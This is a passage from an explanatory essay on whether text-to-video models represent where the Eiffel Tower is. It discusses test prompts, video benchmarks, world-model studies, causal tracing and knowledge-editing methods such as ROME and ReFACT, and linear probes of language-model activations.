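If the model could always draw as well from a description as from a name, naming the tower would help little. The full method, which also rewards later stages of drawing, improved results by 19% on a benchmark of unusual scenes and prompts that need reasoning. The trained model handles text and images in a single network, so the same network might be able to name the tower but not draw it from the description. A failure to draw it therefore wouldn't establish that the fact is missing.

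**Lyon and the French town.** A model that has learned only which words and images occur together can easily leave the tower out of a video of Lyon. The prompt for a French town is a better test because it can reveal a link between the tower and France in general. A prompt that mentions Paris but is set elsewhere, such as "a Parisian woman on a beach in Brazil", is better still. The video could reasonably include a beret, but showing the tower would put it in the wrong place.

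A scorer can also misjudge clips of Lyon, because a steel lattice tower from the 1890s stands on Fourvière hill and looks a lot like the top of the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who counts every such tower as an error will mark down clips that show Lyon accurately.

If a model shows the tower when prompted for Paris in 1850, it may still represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, since someone could know where the tower is without knowing when it was built. A clip without the tower is also hard to interpret, because "1850" might lead the model to show horses and gas lamps, which seldom appear in clips with the tower. Comparing 1850 with 1900 solves this second problem, because Paris had horses and gas lamps in both years but had the tower only in 1900. A model that shows the tower in 1900 and leaves it out in 1850 is doing more than matching the style of the period.

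Suppose a prompt says that the Eiffel Tower has been moved to Rome. Any model that follows instructions well will put the tower beside the Colosseum if asked, so the informative test is to ask for a clip of Paris after the move. But that prompt has to mention both Paris and the tower, and video models may simply draw whatever a prompt mentions. A tester can check for this with "Someone has moved the kettle from the kitchen to the garden. Show the kitchen." If the kettle is still in the kitchen, the model can't handle removals in general, and a tower in the Paris clip is no evidence about its knowledge of geography.

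**Several viewpoints.** The golden dome of Les Invalides is to the right of the Eiffel Tower when seen from the top of the Montparnasse Tower, in the south of the city, and to the left when seen from the top of Sacré-Cœur, in the north. A model could learn these two views separately, because people have filmed both many times. But a single rule covers every other viewpoint too. Anyone north of the line through the tower and the dome sees the dome on the left, and anyone south of it sees the dome on the right. A model that gets this right from a hospital roof or a school playground, where hardly anyone films, probably has something like a map.

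**Less famous buildings.** Success rates will fall as buildings get more obscure, whether the model learns associations or facts, because both come from the same clips. The rate alone is therefore weak evidence for either, and it is more useful to check whether the successes cluster by building. Suppose we run three different prompts for each of many moderately famous buildings, and each prompt succeeds for half of them (another invented figure). If the model has learned a separate, independent association for each kind of scene, all three prompts will succeed for about one building in eight. If all three depend on one stored fact about the building's city, they will all succeed for nearly half the buildings. The buildings should be about equally common in the training data, since otherwise the more famous ones would produce the same clustering.

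### Controls

The most important control is to switch the prompt rewriter off. Chen and colleagues note that ByteDance's Dreamina, one of the products they tested, used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to enhance prompts, so their score for Dreamina measures what DeepSeek-R1 and the video model can do together. With MiniMax H3, a tester can see what the rewriter contributes by running the open part of the system on both the original and the rewritten text from the same starting noise, much as Li and colleagues did with images.

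A tester should also:

- use the same samples of starting noise for both prompts in a pair, such as 1850 and 1900
- repeat the test with weak guidance, which exaggerates the training frequencies less
- count how often the tower appears for "a street in a European city"
- check that the model can draw the tower and Lyon when the prompt names them
- write down what counts as a success before looking at any clips

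The last of these matters because either result can be explained away. If the tower appears in a video of Lyon, a defender can say that the model has the fact but rendered it badly. If it doesn't appear, a sceptic can say that the model merely associates the tower with Paris, and that this association was specific enough to keep it out of Lyon.

Changing the prompt alone can't separate the text encoder's contribution from the denoiser's, but adding a photograph might. In systems that accept a first frame along with the text, we could supply a close-up of the tower's girders with no city visible and the prompt "the camera pulls back". If Parisian streets appear, they can't have come from the words. They could still have come from the encoder if the system also passes the photograph through it, which is possible when the encoder is a vision-language model like the one in H3. A tester would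 have to check this for each system.

### What the benchmarks measure

Several research groups have tested video models on prompts that don't state everything the video should show. None of these tests covers the locations of buildings, but the results give some idea of how well the prompts above would work.

The most useful study is *VideoVerse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). It uses 300 prompts that leave out some of what the video should show, and 793 yes-or-no questions about the results. One prompt describes a horse as the same colour as Tang Sanzang's horse in the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*. Tang Sanzang's horse is white, and Veo 3 and Sora 2 generated a white horse, but two open models, Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo, did not. Of the questions, 77 concern cultural knowledge or common sense of this kind, and 218 check objects and attributes that the prompt mentions outright.

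| Model | Mentioned in the prompt (of 218) | Cultural knowledge and common sense (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 177 (81%) | 63 (82%) |
| Veo 3 | 187 (86%) | 57 (74%) |
| MiniMax Hailuo | 187 (86%) | 52 (68%) |
| OpenSora 2.0 | 181 (83%) | 49 (64%) |
| Wan 2.2 | 184 (84%) | 43 (56%) |

The models score about the same when the prompt says what to draw but differ widely when it doesn't, so poor drawing can't explain much of the gap. The closed models scored highest, but this doesn't show that they contain more knowledge, because Wang and colleagues ran them through their makers' online services, where an outsider can't see whether something rewrites the prompt first. Among the open models, OpenSora 2.0 did best on these 77 questions. The researchers attribute this to its starting from the output of Flux, a strong image generator. If they are right, its extra knowledge came from a separate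 model, as the closed models' may have.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can process video, answered each question without seeing the prompt, because judges that see the prompt tend to report things it mentions that aren't in the video. In a small study with 11 volunteers, its answers to the common-sense questions always matched theirs. The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 the prompts and questions without any video, and it gave confident, correct answers only 4.2% of the time. That seems to understate what it could have inferred, since it surely has information about the famous horse. It probably avoided confident answers because it hadn't been given the video.

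In T2VWorldBench, Chen and colleagues used 1,200 prompts in six domains: physics, nature, activity, culture, causality and objects. Human raters and a vision-language model scored every clip for quality, realism, relevance and consistency, and the overall score is the average of the four. The ten models' averages ranged from 0.60 for Pika 2.2 to 0.68 for Wan 2.1 and LTX Video. But only relevance directly measures whether the clip shows the right thing. The lowest rating is 0.2, so a flawless clip of the wrong building would score:

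(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.8

This is higher than any model's average. A blurry, jerky clip of the right building that scored 1 for relevance and 0.4 for everything else would get 0.55 overall. So we can't tell from these averages how much the models know.

*RISE-Video* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem, because a slight flicker is enough to make a well-reasoned clip count as a failure. Each of its 467 items consists of a starting image and an instruction, and a clip counts as accurate only if it gets full marks for reasoning, consistency over time, physical plausibility and visual quality. The best of 11 models, Hailuo 2.3, was accurate 22.5% of the time, although it scored 76.6% for reasoning alone. Veo 3.1 followed with an accuracy of 22.3% and Sora 2 with 21.3%.

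The geography items in RISE-Video cover rivers, weather and celestial systems, so they don't test whether a model represents the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The spatial items are more relevant because some ask the model to change the viewpoint. The six closed models were accurate on only 6% to 20% of the spatial items. The accuracy measure is harsh, but if models struggle to move the camera around a table, it will be hard to tell whether a wrong view of Paris comes from poor knowledge of geography or from trouble changing the viewpoint.

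Other benchmarks are broader. *LOVE* uses a multimodal model to predict scores for generated videos and answer questions about them, and *T2AV-Compass* (2025) tests video with sound on 500 dense prompts, partly by checking whether the result matches the text. If a prompt names the Eiffel Tower and the clip shows it, the model has linked the name to the right appearance, but it could pass even if it placed the tower in a field. Dense prompts are particularly unsuitable for testing whether the model represents the tower's location, because they leave it little to add.

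These results are all for models from 2025 or earlier, many of which developers have since replaced. Newer models may well score higher, but the benchmarks would still leave out the same things.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model could pass nearly every test we thought of and still have nothing like a coherent picture of the city, as a study of New York taxi routes shows. The models in that study generated directions, not video, but they had a real city to learn, and the researchers had its exact map.

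In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn routes between intersections in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" and "east". The models never received a map. On new pairs of intersections, between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal. A probe could recover the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time.

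The researchers suspected that the tests were too easy to show whether the models had learned the map. They illustrated the problem with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. Showing the tower for "a street in Paris" is a similarly easy test, because almost any model that has seen footage of the city would pass it.

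They therefore designed two stricter tests:

- **Compression:** if two different routes lead to the same intersection, and the destination is the same, the model should accept the same ways of continuing after both.
- **Distinction:** if two routes lead to different situations, the model should accept the continuations that are possible in one and not the other.

A perfect model scores 1 on both compression and distinction. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression and, for distinction, found only 20% of the continuations that should have distinguished two situations. A model trained on random walks through the city scored almost perfectly on distinction but only 0.50 for compression, so it often treated the same corner as two different places.

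The researchers then reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. The random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To rule out the possibility that the model had a good map and just made a few mistakes, they added errors to routes from the real map at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. That map looked much more like Manhattan.

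When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk model still completed about three-quarters of its routes when 75% of the turns were random. Tourist footage of Paris may be more like the shortest routes, since it repeats the same few paths. If so, we should expect a video model to show the view from the Trocadéro well but make mistakes soon after the camera leaves it.

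Large language models can have the same problem as small models trained on directions. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models logic puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored 0.21 for compression because it often gave conflicting answers about what was still possible after two sets of clues that meant the same thing.

Their exact measures need a complete list of legal moves, which a street map provides but a video doesn't. A tester can still apply the idea to prompts. "Paris", "the capital of France" and "the city where Victor Hugo is buried" all refer to the same city, so anything the video can show after one of these prompts should also be possible after the others. If the tower is across the river for one description and missing for another, the model isn't treating them as descriptions of the same city. Videos of Paris and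 Lyon may look alike for the first few seconds of a walk through narrow streets, but they should differ once the camera rises above the roofs.

Inconsistent viewpoints are strong evidence that a video model lacks a detailed map of Paris, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't represent the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris. A model could put the dome of Les Invalides on the wrong side of the tower and still represent the tower as being in Paris, just as a tourist who gets lost in Manhattan can still know that the Empire State Building is in New York.

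In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a model uses its knowledge when it has to learn something new. They trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's laws, but the transformer's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different sets of data. In tests with the board game Othello, models tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves.

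One could adapt this method to Paris, although it means training the model further as well as changing the prompt. Suppose we fine-tune a video model on a few clips in which the sky is purple over the Louvre and Notre-Dame and green over the Colosseum and the Pantheon in Rome, with captions that never name a city. Then we ask for the Eiffel Tower and for other buildings in both cities. If the model groups buildings by city, the sky over the tower should be purple. Following the measures in Vafa and colleagues, we would repeat this with many random assignments of colours to cities and calculate:

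R = P(same colour | two buildings in the same city)

D = P(different colours | two buildings in different cities)

We need both scores because a model that made every sky purple would get a perfect R but a D of zero. The test should also include buildings that don't look Parisian or Roman, because otherwise the model could pass by sorting buildings by architectural style. High scores on both would be good evidence that the system uses a building's city to work out something new, which it couldn't do with only a link from "Paris" to the tower's shape. But the text encoder's vectors might already group the buildings by city before they reach the denoiser.

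## Locating and editing the link between tower and city

To find out whether the text encoder or the denoiser links the Eiffel Tower with Paris, experimenters have to change one part of the system and see what happens to the clip. This also helps show whether the system uses a fact that one of its parts holds. The encoder's vector for "Paris" might contain information about the tower that the denoiser ignores because it has its own link between the city and the tower.

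The main methods for locating and editing this link were developed for language models. Causal tracing is used to search for the activations that an answer depends on. Knowledge editing changes a few weights so that the model behaves as if one fact were different. The best-known edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location in the model from Paris to Rome.

### Tracing a fact through a language model

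*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. It uses causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenters save its activations.
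2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as these enter the network. The model loses track of what the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes very unlikely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one word and one layer they replace the activations with those from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored state carries information that is enough to recover the answer. The indirect effect measures how much of the answer comes back when we restore the state h at word i and layer l:

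IE(i, l) = P(Seattle | noise, h restored at i and l) − P(Seattle | noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for this example from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. The noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it to 0.6 (an invented figure), the indirect effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the drop. Repeating the restoration for every word and layer produces a map of where the information is. The map can be blurry because researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once.

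Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in the language model GPT-2 XL. Restoring a state just before the answer worked well, as expected, but so did restoring a state much earlier, at the last word of the subject's name ("Needle" here). They then disabled the MLP layers at that word, which are the parts of a transformer that process each word's vector separately, and found that restoring the lower states had much less effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and add what the model has learned about it, and that attention later carries the relevant part to the end of the sentence. The weight that linked the bridge to San Francisco in the Golden Gate Bridge example was also in an MLP layer.

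### Moving the tower to Rome

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into a single layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a memory. A vector k that identifies the subject serves as the key, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. The edit takes three steps:

- Find the tower's key, k*, by averaging it over a few dozen short contexts.
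- Search for a value, v*, that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome", while changing its completions of "The Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible.
- Change W so that the key k* now produces v*.

The last step has an exact solution. If we rearrange their formula, the output of the edited matrix W′ for any key k is:

W′k = Wk + s(k) · (v* − Wk*), where s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

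C is a matrix that describes which keys are common in ordinary text, and s(k) measures how closely k matches the tower's key. For the tower, s is 1 and the output is exactly v*. If s were 0.05 for the Louvre (another invented figure), the Louvre's output would move a twentieth as far as the tower's.

After the edit, GPT-J's directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower included a train to Rome. When prompted for what was opposite the tower, it generated the Vatican and placed the Colosseum a few blocks away. Neither prompt mentioned Rome. The directions also put the train journey at under six hours, which is much too short. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible but false details like this.

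"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also introduces CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for testing edits, with paraphrases and questions about neighbouring subjects. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of the paraphrases. Neighbouring subjects, such as the Louvre when the edit is about the tower, kept their correct answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new statement did about as well on the first two measures, but neighbours kept their correct answer only 10.3% of the time.

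Where the edit was made also mattered. On the project website for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues compare ROME with an edit to the attention layers near the end of the network. The late edit did fairly well on the original statement but failed completely on paraphrases. They describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and merely saying it.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a later study, uses the tower's move from Paris to Rome as its running example and lists the features inside the network that most clearly appear or disappear. Features for Roman history, mythology and the Church appeared, and features for French history disappeared, so more than the final word changed. But popes and myths also go with the word "Rome" in ordinary text, so the list alone doesn't show whether the edited model represents the tower's location or has only picked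 up Rome's associations. The train directions are better evidence because they depend on where the tower is.

### What stays in Paris after the edit

The edit is much narrower than these examples suggest because, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, it works in only one direction. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

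*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how language models, mostly GPT-2 and sometimes GPT-J, behave after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. When a prompt about Rome didn't include the words "Eiffel Tower", the edited model behaved as if unedited and produced text about the Colosseum. Prompts about Paris could still produce mentions of the tower. The edited model therefore placed the tower in Rome or in Paris depending on the wording of the prompt.

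This follows from the formula above, because the edit changes the output for keys that resemble the tower's. A prompt about a street in Rome supplies the key for "Rome", for which s should be close to zero, so the output barely changes.

Indirect descriptions cause similar trouble. The author edited the model to give English as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but when a prompt identified her by one of her films, the model still answered "French". An edit to where cheese comes from did not affect "fromage", but it changed the origin the model gave for some named cheeses. The post also cites another project, in which researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", the model continued with "Rome".

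What we call one fact may be several facts in GPT-J's network. It seems too strong to conclude that the model never represented the tower's location and only had separate links in each direction, because the unedited model answers consistently in both directions, and the edit deliberately changed just one of the places that produce those answers. Similarly, secretly altering one page of a guidebook makes the book inconsistent, but doesn't show that it was wrong about the tower before.

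The Rome edit changes the link from the tower to the city, but the prompt "a street in Paris" relies on the link from the city to the tower. If we made the same edit in a video model and the tower still appeared in videos of Paris, the result would match what happens in language models, so it wouldn't show that the video model lacks the location fact.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

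Using edits to locate a fact has a more serious problem. Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one, and then edited each one at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing results did not predict how well an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual place for a ROME edit in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

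Part of the reason is that edits work at almost every layer. Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing located many of the facts outside the layers that researchers usually edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In another, they kept the noise on the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway, which closely matches what tracing measures. Tracing helped predict whether that edit would succeed, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

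An edit can therefore override a fact at a place where the model didn't store it. If changing the text encoder changes the Eiffel Tower clip, we can't infer that the encoder held the original fact, because the new information may have overridden something in the denoiser.

### Tracing in image generators

*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator with the same two main parts as a video model. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match captions with images.

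The researchers used prompts such as "A photo of a dog in a forest", with 168 captions for objects, 560 for artistic styles, and others for colours and actions. They added noise to the words being tested, then restored one layer at a time using its activations from a run without noise. In the denoiser, they repeated the restoration at every step of generation. CLIP then scored how well the image matched the original caption.

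Many layers spread across the 70-layer denoiser could bring back the missing dog or style, and the set of layers differed between objects, styles, colours and actions. In the text encoder, only the state of the first attention layer at the last word of the subject could do so.

Both results could have explanations other than the encoder storing its knowledge in one place and the denoiser spreading it around. The encoder's first attention layer comes directly after the point where the noise enters, and its clean output reflects the undamaged word, so restoring it may do little more than give the encoder the word "dog" back. In the denoiser, the activations at each step partly describe the image taking shape, so copying them from a clean run can copy some of the image. Basu and colleagues found that restoring certain layers could nearly recover the original image even when they had added noise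 to the entire text embedding.

Attention maps copied from one run of a video model to another can carry the layout of the scene with them. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (2025) saved the attention maps from a video of a car, generated with the open model Wan2.1, and used them in a run with a different prompt. The new video kept the structure of the old one and ignored the new prompt. A more careful transfer turned the car red and left nearly everything else unchanged. So if experimenters trace "Paris" in a video denoiser by restoring saved states from an earlier run, the tower could reappear because they copied the layout of a scene that had a tower in it.

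Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the earlier result for the encoder didn't hold for newer systems. They tested SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-style encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. No single encoder state could restore the image in either system. In the denoisers, only about 5% of SD-XL's layers could restore it, and none of DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

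They therefore tried giving most of the denoiser the vectors for one prompt, such as "the President of the United States", and a few neighbouring layers the vectors for another, such as "Joe Biden", instead. If the image changed to show Biden, those few layers controlled who appeared. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough. In SD-XL, it took a handful of the 70 layers through which text enters the denoiser. Five people judged 132 pairs of images from several generators and confirmed the effect 92.58% of the time. DeepFloyd was less regular, because the layers that controlled the British monarch differed from those that controlled the US president.

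This method finds where the denoiser takes in the information, but not where the system stores it, since the experimenters supplied the name "Joe Biden" themselves. We could try something similar on Paris by giving a few layers the vectors for "a street in Lyon" and the rest the vectors for "a street in Paris". If the tower disappeared while the Parisian roofs stayed, the denoiser would at least handle the landmark separately from the streets around it. That would be evidence against the denoiser having only a single state for the streets and the tower together.

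*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) searches for stored knowledge in transformer-based denoisers, which are closer to those in current video models. The method would need changing for some of these video models, such as MiniMax H3, because they have no separate layers for taking in text.

### What edits to the text encoder change

Basu and colleagues followed their 2023 tracing study with a method that edits the encoder's first attention layer in less than a second. One edit replaced Donald Trump with Joe Biden as the US president. Afterward, the CLIP score for a caption with Trump as president fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for one with Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit to the encoder's other attention layers had no useful effect. Unlike in the experiments by Hase and colleagues, editing seemed to work only in the layer that tracing had identified.

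But Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) succeeded by editing a different part of the same kind of encoder. Their method, *ReFACT*, adapts ROME to Stable Diffusion and changes one MLP layer, which contains 0.24% of the system's parameters. For most of the facts they edited, the middle and upper layers worked better than the lowest ones. To make the system show Prince William as the Prince of Wales, they searched for a value that moved the encoder's vector for "The Prince of Wales" close to its vector for "Prince William" and away from its vectors for "Prince Charles" and unrelated phrases.

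The table compares ReFACT with TIME on 100 edits to people's roles and the appearance of things. TIME is an earlier method that edits the layers where text enters the denoiser. The last row gives results for the unedited generator when the prompt states the new fact.

| Method | Success on the edited prompt | Success on related prompts | Unrelated prompts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1% | 4% | 99% |
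| TIME | 52% | 43% | 75% |
| ReFACT | 93% | 87% | 95% |
| No edit, new fact in the prompt | 98% | 97% | 99% |

The comparison is unfair because TIME is designed for old and new prompts that share some words, as in "roses" and "blue roses". Even on a dataset of that type, TIME succeeded on 64% of related prompts and ReFACT on 88%. Changing the encoder therefore seems at least as effective as changing the entrance to the denoiser.

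We know less about what the encoder contained before the edit. It may have represented Charles as the Prince of Wales, with the denoiser drawing whomever the vectors indicated. Or it may have passed on little more than the phrase "The Prince of Wales", which the denoiser associated with Charles's face because the two had appeared together in many captioned photographs. The edit would work in both cases, because it makes the denoiser respond to the phrase as it would to the name "Prince William". Given Hase and colleagues' results, we can't use the edit's success to decide between these possibilities.

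These are also facts about roles and appearances, and a role is easier to edit this way than a location, because the edit can replace one person with another but can't replace the Eiffel Tower with Rome. The target would have to be something like "the Eiffel Tower in Rome", and editing the encoder to produce that vector would be much like adding "in Rome" to every prompt about the tower. The edit could work even if the denoiser had no information about geography.

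Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, suspected that methods for editing text-to-image models were changing the response to particular phrases rather than the underlying facts. Their benchmark, CAKE, contains 100 entries, each with two false facts and 15 test prompts. One entry makes Tim Cook president of the United States and Jeff Bezos the male lead in *Titanic*. Some tests use the edited phrase in a new scene, such as the president eating an apple. Others paraphrase it as "the leader of the United States", ask for both edited people in one image, or check that the American flag still looks normal.

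They found that existing edits often failed on paraphrases. After an edit to "the president of the United States", a request for "the American president" could produce a distorted face that resembled neither the old president nor the new one. When a prompt involved two edits, the image often reflected only one. ReFACT had done well on related prompts, but many of those repeated the edited phrase and just added a setting, such as a park or a balcony.

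Gu and colleagues also objected to how earlier studies counted successes. Those studies accepted an image if it was closer to the new fact than to the old one, which a picture of neither man can easily manage. CAKE instead generates images directly from the new fact, for example from the prompt "Tim Cook", and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their CLIP scores. An edited image then passes only if

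CLIP score ≥ μ − 2σ

If the mean were 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.02, the threshold would be 0.26. An image that scored 0.22 for Tim Cook and 0.20 for the old president would then pass the earlier test but fail this one, so ReFACT's percentages may be too high.

In the paper's own solution, a language model checks each prompt against a list of changed facts and rewrites any prompt that refers to one of them before the generator receives it. This performed better overall than the methods that edit weights. A product can therefore act as if a fact had changed, even when the prompt is paraphrased, without any change to the encoder or denoiser.

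These image studies show that the encoder can control what the denoiser draws. For the older generators, we shouldn't assume that the encoder has better information about the world than the denoiser. CLIP also learned from captioned images, so its link between Paris and the tower might be the same kind of association as the denoiser's. In a video model such as H3, the encoder is instead a language model trained on ordinary text.

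### Whether the encoder's fact is the whole model's

Suppose the encoder in H3 represents the fact that the tower is in Paris and the denoiser doesn't. Whether the text-to-video model as a whole represents the fact then depends partly on whether the fact affects the video. If the denoiser doesn't use the information about the tower's location in the encoder's vectors, the model meets Harding's information condition but not the use condition, and it would have to meet both to represent the fact.

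If the denoiser relies on the encoder, it seems reasonable to credit the whole model with the fact. We don't usually require every part of a system to contain what the system represents. When a person draws the tower, their memory of where it is need not be in the part of the brain that moves the pencil. Andy Clark and David Chalmers even argued in 1998 that a man with memory loss can believe what is written in a notebook that he always carries and automatically trusts. The denoiser is connected to its encoder much more closely than the man is to his notebook, since it can't take in a prompt any other way.

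A company can truthfully say that its text-to-video model represents where the tower is if the encoder does and the denoiser uses that representation. The company just can't cite this as evidence of what networks learn from video, because the encoder is a language model and would represent the location just as well if the denoiser couldn't draw the tower. Someone could reasonably object that crediting the video model with the fact therefore teaches us nothing about video generation, but that limits what we can infer from the claim without making it false.

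The prompt rewriter is a harder case. It also affects the clip, but only by passing words to the video model, and a user who knew Paris could have typed the same words. If we credit the model with what its rewriter contributes, we should perhaps also credit it with what a well-informed user contributes. That seems wrong, so it is better to count the rewriter as part of the product but not of the model.

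### The missing experiment

None of these studies edited a video model to place a landmark in another city, and apparently no other published study has. Trying this on an open model would be the most direct way to test which part of the model links the tower with Paris.

H3 without its rewriter is a good candidate. Its encoder is a GPT-style language model, so ROME should be fairly easy to adapt. The edit has to come before the encoder's 50th layer, because the denoiser takes its vectors from there. The experimenters could run the edited language model by itself and ask for directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower. If the directions still lead to Paris, there is no point in generating video. Wan2.1 has a version with only 1.3 billion parameters that would need much less compute, but its encoder belongs to the T5 family. Basu and colleagues had trouble with the T5 encoder in DeepFloyd because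 it spreads information about a subject over the words that follow, and their edits changed only the vector for the subject's last word.

The experimenters would make two separate edits, each starting from the original model:

- **In the encoder**, they would move the tower to Rome in both directions, so that "the Eiffel Tower" leads to Rome, "Rome" leads to the tower, and "Paris" no longer does.
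- **In the denoiser**, they would change a small set of weights until one particular prompt, "the Eiffel Tower from a nearby street", produces Roman streets. They would not train it on any other view or on prompts that name a city.

After each edit, they would generate clips for the tower alone, a street in Rome and a street in Paris, using the same starting noise as before the edit. The table gives the outcome that each explanation predicts. These predictions are inferences, not results.

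| Edit and prompt | Only an association in the denoiser | The encoder holds the fact and the denoiser uses it | The denoiser holds the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder edited, the tower alone | Parisian streets | Roman streets | Parisian streets |
| Encoder edited, a street in Rome | No tower | The tower | No tower |
| Encoder edited, a street in Paris | The tower | No tower | The tower |
| Denoiser edited, the tower alone | Rome in the edited view, Paris in most others | Rome in the edited view, Paris in most others | Rome in every view |
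| Denoiser edited, a street in Rome | No tower | No tower | The tower, if the fact works in both directions |
| Denoiser edited, a street in Paris | The tower | The tower | No tower, if the fact works in both directions |

A strong enough edit to the encoder may act like the words "in Rome" and make almost any denoiser draw Rome, even one that never used the encoder's information about the tower. The experimenters should therefore also run Harding's erasure test on the encoder's vector for "Eiffel Tower", removing what it contains about the tower's city without adding a new city. If the denoiser then draws streets that could be from anywhere, it was relying on the encoder. If it still draws Parisian streets, it has its own link between the tower and Paris, which could be either an association or a fact.

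The denoiser edit would have to show which of these is true, and a negative result on the street prompts wouldn't be enough, since language models fail that test as well. It would be more informative to edit only the view from a nearby street and then prompt the model for the view from the top of the tower. The video should now show the Tiber if the denoiser had stored one location and used it for every scene, but should still show the Seine if it had a separate association for each kind of scene.

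## Reading location from the model's activations

Experimenters can also look for the tower's city without editing the model, by training a probe on its activations for a prompt such as "the Eiffel Tower from a nearby street." The best-known claim that language models contain a map of the world is based on probing.

### How to train and test a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations contain the latitude and longitude of places. We run each place name through the model, save its activations at one layer as a row of a matrix A, and put the true coordinates in the matching row of a matrix Y. A linear probe is a set of weights W that converts one into the other as accurately as possible:

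minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents in the training data. The model itself doesn't change. We then score the probe on places left out of its training:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average location)

A perfect probe scores 1. One that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

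The model produces thousands of activations for each landmark, so a probe can find a combination that fits almost any labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. Here, we would assign each landmark a random city, keep that city for every prompt about it, and train a second probe on the random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first on new prompts about the same landmarks, the first may only have memorised which city goes with each landmark.

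Holding out whole landmarks is a stricter test. Training a probe on other landmarks, such as the Louvre, could not teach it which random city we had assigned to the Eiffel Tower. So if a probe reliably places landmarks it has never trained on, it must be using something they share with other landmarks in the same city.

Even then, the model may make no use of the information, so Harding's use condition still calls for an intervention.

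### Maps in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places. They ran each name through Meta's Llama-2 language models and trained linear probes on the activations at the name's last token to predict the place's coordinates. On held-out places, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91. A more flexible, nonlinear probe did only slightly better, at 0.93. Adding a request for the coordinates to the prompt made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve the location whenever it processes the name.

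They acknowledged a weakness in this result. Suppose the model has a separate feature for each country. A probe could then produce decent latitudes by giving the feature for France a weight of about 46, the one for Japan about 36, and so on. The map would look good, but the coordinates would come from the probe, and the model would only be sorting places by country.

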